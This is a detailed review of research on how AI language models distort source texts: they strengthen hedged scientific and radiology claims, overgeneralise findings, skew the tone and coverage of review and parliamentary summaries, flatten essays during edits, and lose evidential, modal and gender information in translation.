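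The judge detected a change in strength in 15 to 25 percent of the claims that appeared in both an abstract and its rewrite, and in 2 to 5 percent of the X-ray sentences. These rates are lower than for single sentences, but the academic rewrites tended much more toward strengthening, with 3.1 to 11.3 claims strengthened for every one weakened. Claude Haiku 4.5 strengthened 21 percent of claims and weakened just under 2 percent. The researchers call this initial evidence because humans have not yet validated the document version of the judge.

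A text can also pass through a model more than once, for instance when someone uses AI to summarise an article that was written with AI. To imitate this, each model paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased its own paraphrase, and so on for five rounds. The judge compared every version with the original.

Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first round of rewriting, but X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20 percent of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40 percent after five. Across the models, the share strengthened grew by 13 to 20 percentage points, while the share made less certain stayed flat. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). The wording then changed to "may be present" and later to "are present".

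A possible reason is that radiologists hedge more. The X-ray sentences had 4.84 hedging words or phrases per 100 words and the scientific findings had 1.54, so there were more hedges for repeated paraphrasing to remove. Belem and colleagues note that this difference fits the pattern but doesn't prove that hedging is the cause.

### From "was effective" to "is effective"

"Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a generic, a statement about a whole category without specifying how many of its members it covers. It could mean some statins or all of them, in some patients or in everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee checked summaries for three signs of a broad conclusion: generics, results in the present tense ("is effective" where the study reported "was effective"), and recommendations absent from the original. They coded a text's conclusion as generalised if its results contained at least one of these.

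They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They could compare all ten models on the 100 medical abstracts. The right-hand column shows the results when the prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Generalised conclusions, simple request | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
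| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The paper's best-known figure is its report that the worst three models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Those numbers are the percentage points by which the models' rates exceeded the abstracts' rate of 20 percent. The 26 is for DeepSeek with the simple request, and the 73 is for Llama 3.3 with the accuracy instruction.

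Peters and Chin-Yee also tested GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek on 100 full-length clinical articles for which *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published summaries by medical experts. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of containing one were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

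An odds ratio is easy to misread because it can be much larger than the ratio of the two rates. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Llama 3.3's rate of 89 percent corresponds to odds of about 8.1, and the abstracts' 20 percent to odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is therefore about 32 (39 after the paper's statistical adjustments), although Llama's rate is only about four and a half times the abstracts'. If 30 percent of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68 percent of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the rate.

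The paper's abstract nonetheless describes the models as "nearly five times more likely" to generalise. Utrecht University's press statement, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, exaggerated the finding by presenting the 73 percent as the share of cases in which chatbots "produce inaccurate conclusions". Peters and Chin-Yee had tested only whether a conclusion was broader than the one in the source.

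The human summaries used for comparison also set a high standard, because experts writing for doctors have little reason to oversell a trial. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices might do worse.

They recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but the evidence for this recommendation is weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded the medical abstracts by 20 percentage points and is not counted among the six models that overgeneralised, although ChatGPT-4.5, which is, exceeded them by only one point more. Belem and colleagues' results don't favour Claude either, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the highest distortion on news.

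Both studies use the source text as the standard, but an abstract may itself claim too much. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different parts of the text. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A summary that matches such an abstract exactly can still leave readers more confident than the full paper would.

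### How people and models read generics

Whether a generic misleads readers depends on how broadly they interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this with 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each person read 18 research conclusions, some written as generics, some in the past tense, and some with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was on five-point scales. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

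Overall, people took generics to apply more widely than the other versions. Laypeople rated them about 0.3 points broader than psychologists did and about 0.5 points broader than biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points above laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points above. A scientist who writes a generic such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" for colleagues may therefore mean something narrower than a lay reader or a chatbot will take from it. The models' ratings show that they treat generics as broad and well-supported statements, although the ratings are not beliefs.

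When people were asked how best to report a solid result from one study, 64 percent chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Only 6 percent chose a generic claim with no qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52 percent of the time, often with the explanation that it was easier for non-experts to interpret, while DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the human participants. Many people still disliked the hedge "might", and one wrote that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all".

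These results also bear on Peters and Chin-Yee's proposal that developers instruct chatbots to report findings in the past tense. Psychologists and biomedical researchers narrowed their reading of a past-tense claim more than laypeople did, and Peters and colleagues cite earlier work in which laypeople took past-tense claims to be as general as generics. The past tense may therefore protect experts better than the people who most need a summary, and the phrase "This study suggests" looks safer than the past tense alone.

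### When a qualifier can go

Peters and Chin-Yee partly accept the objection that a short summary for lay readers may reasonably drop qualifiers. They write that these readers want to know what a result means for them now, and that generics can make science easier to follow. Since they did not check whether the evidence justified the broader claims, some of the overgeneralisations they identified may be both true and useful. But they reply that someone who asks only for a summary of a text wants to know what the text says.

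The objection only partly holds for one of their examples. According to an abstract, the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, improved blood-sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. Llama 3.3 described it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. A parent can do without the doses, but the 26 weeks matter more because a teenager may take the drug for years. There was also nothing about safety in the conclusion that Llama was condensing.

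The objection is weaker for certainty, because hedges take up little space. Belem and colleagues did find that shorter rewrites were more likely to gain certainty, but among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty in about 45 to 55 percent of cases. The scientific paraphrases also were not meant to simplify the text for a lay audience.

### Asking for accuracy

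In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). They suggest, but did not test, that the effect resembles telling a person not to think of a pink elephant.

Summary length could also explain the increase. A summary counted as generalised if it contained even one broad statement, so if the instruction led models to write longer summaries, it also gave them more chances to include one. The effect isn't universal, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less when given the instruction.

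Belem and colleagues had more success when they added three instructions to the original request, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. Only the third instruction brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. The other two reduced both but left the imbalance toward increases unchanged.

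Even with the full prompt, about two in five sentences made claims that were too strong or too weak. Asking a chatbot to keep the source's certainty still seems worthwhile, and a general request for accuracy is a poor substitute.

### The dispute over temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the program chooses each word. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable next word, a method called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks a less probable one.

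Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for important summaries. In their data, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 percent lower at 0 than at 0.7, based on 400 summaries at 0. Belem and colleagues, however, found that greedy decoding (equivalent to a temperature of 0) distorted certainty 9 to 20 percent more than a temperature of 1 did, and most of the additional changes made claims stronger.

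Both results can be right, because lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely wording more often, whether or not that wording is cautious. If a model paraphrasing "may reduce pain" gives "reduces" a probability of 55 percent and "may reduce" 45 percent, the hedge survives in about 45 percent of paraphrases at temperature 1 and in none at temperature 0. If the probabilities were reversed, temperature 0 would preserve the hedge every time. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the most likely wording could easily have been cautious in one and confident in the other.

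Evidence from a third task is inconclusive, but it doesn't favor low temperatures. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) asked nine models to choose phrases such as "likely" or "very unlikely" to describe numerical predictions. Higher temperatures made the choices match the numbers slightly better but made them much less consistent from one run to the next.

For anyone who wants to preserve hedges, Belem and colleagues' result is more relevant, because they measured certainty directly and found more distortion in all five models. Using temperature 0 may still help preserve the scope of claims, but this is best tested on the given model and task. Users of chat apps often can't change the setting.

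### Why certainty rises

Genre seems to be part of the cause. Switching from paraphrase to news raised distortion by 27 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 15 for Gemini, the two models that most readily adopted the stock phrases of science journalism. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the papers' own "We find", and its rate rose by only 7 points. Radiology has firm conventions for expressing doubt, which would fit the lower rates there.

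But genre can't be the whole explanation, because the models also changed certainty in plain paraphrases. Differences in the prompts also make the fields harder to compare. Belem and colleagues told the models to avoid copying phrases from the scientific findings, which practically forces a model to reword "suggests". The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule, and the prompt for simplifying them told the models to preserve all clinical information.

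If models are applying a house style, they should also tone down sources that are more emphatic than that style. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a model summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos, most of them misleading. Both tentative words and words expressing certainty were rarer in the summaries. The model was small and old, and the researchers counted words instead of comparing claims, so this is only weak evidence that models tone down emphatic sources.

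Researchers often suspect that preference training leads models to overclaim. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgments of which answers are better, and people may prefer answers that sound decisive. Belem and colleagues cite research on question answering in which a preference for confident wording emerged after this stage. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, generalised less than ChatGPT-4o, which would make sense if the newer model had undergone less of this tuning.

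That result comes from one model, and other results fit the theory poorly. Claude models also go through preference training, yet they generalised least in the same study, and GPT-5.4 weakens scientific findings more often than it strengthens them. Giving a model the same rewriting task before and after preference training would test the theory decisively, but neither study did this.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with. They asked each model how far it supported or opposed the scientific findings, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and in the wrong direction. This counts against agreement as the main cause, but it does not rule out that models may replace cautious wording with familiar phrases from their training data, whether or not they "agree" with the claim. There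 are more familiar phrasings for a general finding about sleep than for a shadow on one patient's lung, which would also fit the lower rates for X-rays.

### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralise more, but the newest models they tested dated from early 2025. In Belem and colleagues' 2026 tests, which included models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the larger models did no worse than the small ones, or only slightly worse.

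The closest check on later models used a harder task, writing research reports from many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) gave this task to seven AI systems and extracted the main conclusions from their reports. For each conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An LLM judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more means that the report materially overstates its case.

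| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, range over four sets of questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Newer systems still overstate claims, and the GPT models did best and Gemini worst, as in Belem and colleagues' news task. But weighing dozens of conflicting documents is a different skill from keeping a "may" in a paraphrase. The scale also measures only overstatement, so it can't show whether the GPT models still weaken claims.

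## What do AI summaries leave out or emphasise?

Suppose 100 people review a kettle. Seventy recommend it, nearly all because it boils quickly, and 40 of those 70 also like its looks. The other 30 don't recommend it, 20 because the lid broke within a year and 10 because it is noisy. Two summaries of these reviews might read as follows.

| | Wording | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A | Most buyers recommend this kettle. They like how quickly it boils, and many praise its looks. Some mention the lid. | A good kettle with a minor flaw |
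| Summary B | Many buyers would not recommend this kettle. The most common complaint is a lid that breaks within a year. Others find it noisy. | A kettle to avoid |

The reviews support every sentence in both summaries, so a program that checked atomic claims would pass them. Much of the distortion comes from vague words. "Most" could mean 51 buyers or 99, and readers can't tell from "some" that one buyer in five ended up with a broken lid. A fairer summary would be about the same length: "Seventy of 100 buyers recommend this kettle, mostly because it boils quickly, but 20 report that the lid broke within a year."

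Researchers can't easily count errors of omission or emphasis, because people disagree about what the right balance of content is. They usually measure something related, such as the tone of a text or how much of each speaker's contribution the summary keeps.

### Hotel and product reviews

*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI-written review summaries for 905 US hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. It used VADER, a program that scores the emotional words in a text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with around 2.5 to 3 stars, and also wider for hotels with few reviews.

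The method may explain part of this gap. VADER adds up the scores of individual words and compresses the total, so any paragraph with far more praise than criticism scores close to 1. If 85 percent of a hotel's reviews score 0.95 and the rest score −0.6, the reviews average about 0.72. A summary with praise and complaints in those proportions could still score above 0.9. The effect would be large for hotels with mixed reviews, which is where Quan and Shen found the widest gap. A better test would check whether complaints that many guests make, such as dirty rooms, appear in the summary.

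For *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models individually summarise 1,000 long Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o mini labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed. The first four rows below come from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025). The last two come from the researchers' replies to peer reviewers, who had asked them to test other models.

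| Model | Framing changed, product reviews | Framing changed, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

The twelve figures average 26.4 percent. All six models are now old, and most were small even when released. But the two newest, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, did worse than most of the others, so the problem may not have gone away with time.

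Labelling errors could account for much of the lower rates. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's labels matched the buyers' own star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it also mislabelled 8 percent of the summaries, and the two sets of errors were unrelated, about 15 percent of pairs would show a change that hadn't happened. The share of false changes is probably lower, because a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is also hard to label.

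One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. A buyer lists what she likes about a Samsung tablet, then a longer series of faults, and ends by saying she returned it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative, though both end with the return. The summary arguably conveys the buyer's verdict well, and it is the review's label that may be wrong.

ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reported that the models lean positive. However, when the first four models summarised product reviews, the most common change was from a positive review to a neutral summary. Only about 4 percent of their summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive.

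### The purchase experiment

Alessa and colleagues tested whether that last kind of change affects what people buy. They chose examples with extreme changes and recruited 70 people. Some read the original neutral or negative reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, and others read AI summaries that wrongly presented those reviews as positive. Participants chose to buy 83.7 percent of the time after reading the summaries and 52.3 percent after reading the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. Those who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more.

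This is good evidence that a wrongly positive summary can sell a product. It doesn't show much about the effect of AI summaries in general, because no group read accurate ones. An accurate summary of a lukewarm review might have put people off as much as the review did.

News coverage has often missed this limit. The size of the effect is also easy to misread. The paper's abstract and UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* both say people were 32 percent more likely to buy, but the difference is about 31 percentage points, which makes a purchase 60 percent more likely. Live Science also wrote that the models hallucinated 60 percent of the time when users asked about the reviews. The hallucination figure comes from a separate test, in which models had to judge from memory whether news events had happened after their training ended.

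### The start, the middle and the end

Position bias is a tendency to favour material because of where it appears in the input. Language models have often made better use of the beginning and end of a long text than of the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". As a model writes, a mechanism called attention gives a weight to each token in the input. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes research in which tokens near either end received high weights whether or not they were relevant.

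Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document in five different positions. They measured position bias as the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across those positions. In English, the difference was 6.8 percentage points for the very small Qwen3 1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2.

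That is reassuring for search answers, where the question determines what the model looks for. It is less reassuring for summaries, where the model chooses what to include. It may be able to find a caveat in the middle of a report and still leave it out.

Alessa and colleagues divided each source into thirds and used an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers, to measure how similar each third was to the summary. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. By this measure, 4 to 8 percent of summaries by the four older models were biased, compared with 13 to 24 percent of those by Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The average was 10.1 percent.

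These numbers are hard to interpret. The opening of an interview usually introduces the guest and the topic, so a good summary ought to resemble it. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) also reports that embedding models can give more weight to the start of a text. If a summary follows the order of its source, its first sentences will cover the source's opening, so the measure may show a bias even if the summary covers all parts of the source equally.

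In one of the 18 fixes they tried, Alessa and colleagues had Llama 3 8B summarise the three parts of each product review separately and gave each part about a third of the final length. The share of summaries that counted as biased rose from 7.0 to 15.1 percent. Either the fix failed badly, or the score measures something other than neglect of the middle.

### Who gets heard in a summary of a debate

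Omissions matter more when a text contains many people's views, because someone whose view is left out has no way to correct the summary. The order of the views can also affect the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal in which grouping tweets by dialect could lead summaries to favour whichever group came first.

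Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, examined 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates. They needed a new measure because ordinary scores barely reflect who said what. In a made-up debate about buying doughnuts for an office, a summary that swapped the positions of a supporter and an opponent got a higher BERTScore (0.72) than a correct paraphrase (0.62).

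To solve this, the researchers had a language model read the summary and reconstruct what each speaker had said, then compared each reconstruction with the original speech. If a summary ignores a speaker, there is nothing to reconstruct and the score is close to zero. This method lowered the swapped summary's score to 0.50, below the paraphrase's 0.56. Three experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96 percent of them accurate.

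The table shows predicted scores, calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients, for speakers at different points in a debate when a model summarises the whole transcript in one step.

| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
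| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

GPT-5 covered speakers far more evenly than the other models. The Claude models favoured early speakers, and the two small models left out many people in the middle. Some of this emphasis on early speakers may be defensible, since the people who open a debate in the European Parliament often speak for a committee or a whole political group. But GPT-5's results show that a summary can cover the opening speakers well without leaving out those in the middle.

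Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries by theme reduced the bias, but telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients imply that the separate summaries raise the middle speaker's score from 0.18 to 0.26 but lower the first speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38. The method therefore divides the space more evenly, which is an improvement only if the speakers deserve similar amounts.

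Cunningham and colleagues also found a political slant. Summaries by the Claude models kept more of what left-of-centre parties had said, and so did Phi-4's once the step-by-step method had reduced the effect of speaking order. The slant came mainly from leaving out more of what other parties said, and the models did not clearly misrepresent those parties more often. The researchers controlled for speaking order but not for the content of the speeches, so the result could be partly explained by one side making more concrete proposals than the other. The debates also date from 2005 and 2006, when the parties and issues were different.

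### Minority views in public consultations

When governments ask for public comments, they may receive thousands, and few officials will read them all. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise such comments, using 3,000 written opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a small model on judgments from 3,600 people and tested it on judgments from another 900. Its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), though more closely than those of any general-purpose LLM judge they tried.

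For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well summaries represented people's opinions, those who said their view on tariffs differed scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. The researchers also used software to find unusual opinions, such as the view that tariffs encourage useful conversations about race. The average gaps were then 0.03 and 0.04. When they chose opinions at random instead, the gap almost disappeared.

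Minority views fare worse, but only modestly. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07. Some gap is unavoidable, because a short summary can't give one person's unusual argument the same space as an argument that 300 people made. An average doesn't show how many minority views the summaries omitted entirely, which is probably more important for a consultation.

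Unlike Cunningham and colleagues, these researchers found no meaningful effect of order, probably because many of the opinions overlap. If a model skips an opinion in the middle of the input, someone else has probably made the same point, whereas a member of parliament's contribution is lost unless the summary names that person.

*How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism* (Kaeberlein and Alikhani, 2025) found that AI's measured tone can reduce the representation of relevant voices, most visibly on human rights topics. A summary that reports a government's denial and a victim's testimony in the same calm tone may look balanced but lose what mattered in the testimony.

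Neither the parliamentary nor the consultation study compared the models with people. A peer reviewer criticised Alessa and colleagues for the same omission, and they replied that people can't realistically write summaries at the scale on which companies use AI. That is a fair point about product reviews, but parliaments already employ people to write reports of debates. Without a comparison, it is unclear whether GPT-5 would leave out more or fewer speakers than those people do.

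### Edits that change the argument

Someone who asks an AI system to correct their grammar is not asking it to leave anything out. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested such requests on 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised them in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave the original drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to fixing only its grammar.

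In one draft, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit reversed the comparison, dropped the "perhaps", and turned the student's doubt into a condition for going ahead.

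To look for a wider pattern, the researchers used embeddings to map each essay before and after revision. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. All three models moved them further, mostly in the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns. Personal anecdotes and colloquial phrases often disappeared.

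The evidence that meaning changed is weaker than the evidence that style did. A more formal essay can appear at a different point on the map while making the same argument, and the researchers give examples of changed conclusions but no count. Many of the expert's comments also concerned claims and evidence, so a model that received them with an instruction to fix only the grammar had conflicting requests. But the comments can't explain all of the changes, since the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the models worked without them.

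Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who let it write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 69 percent higher than among people without access. However, these heavy users chose to rely on the model, and people without a strong opinion may be more likely to do so. They also felt the result was less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with it. Participants who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without access.

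Models seem especially likely to leave out personal experience. *DOCKET* (2026) examined comments on proposed US regulations that models wrote without a draft to work from. Only 0.8 percent of the claims in these comments drew on experience. Procedure accounted for 60 percent of the claims, compared with 16 percent in comments by people.

### Simpler words, less precise claims

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o mini simplify expert-written summaries of papers on language technology. Readers from other scientific and technical fields compared the two versions. They found the AI version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons and simpler in 70. They judged the experts' English more natural in only 14 comparisons and rated the two versions equal on this in 42.

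For readers outside the field, then, the AI version was often more useful than a specialist's. The cost was in the details:

| Expert's summary | AI simplification | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 86.6% "F1" | "an accuracy of 86.6%" | F1 combines how many of a program's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. Accuracy is a different measure. |
| "latent variables" | "hidden elements" | A statistical term that a reader could look up has become a phrase that they can't. |
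| A dictionary "not suitable" for direct use in generating text | "not easy" to use for creating sentences | A limitation has become an inconvenience. |

A non-specialist would lose little by reading "hidden elements". Changing F1 to accuracy is worse, because "accuracy" looks precise and could lead someone to compare the figure with results on a different scale. It is safer to keep the technical term and explain it, as GPT-4o mini did when it called a problem "very complex and difficult (NP-hard)".

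Computer scientists later edited 47 of the simplified texts, with instructions to keep technical terms where accuracy required them and to preserve the strength of each claim. In one, they changed "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon". The edited texts required about one more year of schooling to read than the AI versions, according to a standard readability formula. Im and Färber asked readers which version seemed easier but did not test their comprehension, so it is unclear whether the extra precision would have been worth the effort.

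## What changes in translation and over repeated rewriting?

A summary can stay as vague as its source, but a translation often can't, because the grammar of the new language may require information that the source didn't give. The Turkish word *gelmiş* is a complete sentence. *Gel-* means "come", and the ending *-miş* puts the event in the past and shows that the speaker inferred it (perhaps from a coat in the hall) or heard about it, rather than seeing it. The word doesn't indicate whether a man or a woman came. English needs a subject, usually a gendered pronoun, and has no verb ending equivalent to *-miş*.

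| English version | How the speaker knows | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| He came. | Lost, so the sentence reads as plain fact | Male, added |
| Apparently he came. | Kept | Male, added |
| She is said to have come. | Narrowed to hearsay, which rules out the coat in the hall | Female, added |
| Apparently they came. | Kept | Open, but "they" may look plural |

"He came" is the most natural of these but the least faithful. Someone translating it back into Turkish would probably write *geldi*, the ordinary past tense, which suggests that the speaker saw the event or vouches for it. The original doubt is lost, and a later translator couldn't recover it from the English sentence.

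### Saying how you know

Linguists call endings such as *-miş* evidentials. The rule that *-di* means "witnessed" and *-miş* means "not witnessed" is a simplification. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) showed this with 75 native speakers, who completed sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". Both are second-hand reports, but among answers that used either ending, people chose *-miş* 32 percent of the time after trustworthy sources and 48 percent after doubtful ones. The ending therefore also conveys how far the speaker trusts the source, which the English word "reportedly" only partly captures.

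Ten language models did the same task. Gemma 3 27B, which gave the most usable answers, shifted in the same direction as people but chose *-miş* only 1.5 and 11 percent of the time in the two conditions. Most of the others showed no reliable shift, and one shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Most of these models were small, and the task was to fill a gap, not to translate. But a model that rarely chose *-miş* when translating would usually put a neighbour's gossip into the Turkish form that people prefer for official announcements.

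Human translators lose evidentials too. Kozera-Sławomirska's *Эвиденциальность в турецко-русском сопоставительном освещении* compared passages of Orhan Pamuk's novel *The Museum of Innocence* with the published Russian translation. Russian has no grammatical evidentials, and the translation either dropped the meaning of the Turkish suffix *-mış* or made up for it only partly.

An accurate translation sometimes has to express uncertainty that the source doesn't. In Japanese, a speaker normally marks another person's feelings as inferred, so "My mother is lonely" needs something like "seems". *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (2025) reports that Weblab could add this marker when translating such sentences, while Llama 3, the stronger model at Japanese overall, sometimes got the meaning or the syntax wrong. If a translation were checked for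 changes in certainty only by comparing the two sentences, a correct "seems" would be counted as a distortion.

Languages also differ in how their speakers hedge. According to research cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Japanese speakers use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" by default, while German and Mandarin speakers use more words that strengthen a claim. Keeping every Japanese "I think" in an English translation may make a confident writer sound unsure, but dropping them all will erase some real doubt.

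### "May", "must" and "shall"

"May" can express possibility or permission, and "must" can express a conclusion or a duty. "John may leave NY now", an example from *Use of Modality and Negation in Semantically-Informed Syntactic MT* (2015), gives permission, while "The drug may cause nausea" expresses a possibility. German typically uses *dürfen* for permission and *können* for possibility, so a translator working into German has to decide which meaning the writer intended.

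Two correct translations can make a claim stronger. French *peut* means both "may" and "can", so "the drug may cause nausea" can become *peut provoquer*, which could be translated back into English as "can cause". On the causal scale that Sumner and colleagues used for press releases, "can" ranks above "might".

"Shall" is hard to translate in contracts and laws. "The tenant shall repair the roof" imposes a duty, but the German word that looks most like "shall", *soll*, is often weaker ("is supposed to"). *Soll* can also mark hearsay, as in *Er soll reich sein* ("He is said to be rich").

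There seem to be no measured error rates for modal verbs in AI translation. The nearest evidence comes from English text that models write themselves. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) compared such text with human writing in four collections and found that the models used words such as "must" and "should" less often in all four. In student essays, GPT-4o used 25 of these words per 10,000, compared with 53 for the students. An AI translator with the same tendency might soften obligations, but working from a source text should limit the effect.

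### He, she or neither

The evidence on gender is better. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested systems on 3,950 sentences in six languages without gendered pronouns, including Turkish, Persian and Finnish. GPT-4 chose the right English pronoun in 89 percent of the sentences where context made clear who was meant, but its accuracy was close to zero in the rest.

Part of that failure comes from the marking scheme. For sentences with no clue to gender, the correct answer was "one", as in "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy", which few English speakers would write. (The word in the Turkish original means "tired", so the reference translation is also wrong.) The lean toward men is more telling. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. A much smaller model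 that the researchers trained on such sentences scored 88 percent overall, though its general translation was slightly worse, so developers can largely remove this lean through training.

GPT-4 is old, but newer tests found the same bias toward masculine forms. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), every system favored masculine forms when translating job titles from Basque, and exaggerated the real imbalance between men and women in those jobs. *ConGA* (2026) found that two models also defaulted to masculine forms when translating gender-neutral English words, such as "doctor", into a language that requires a gendered form.

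### Politeness and idiom

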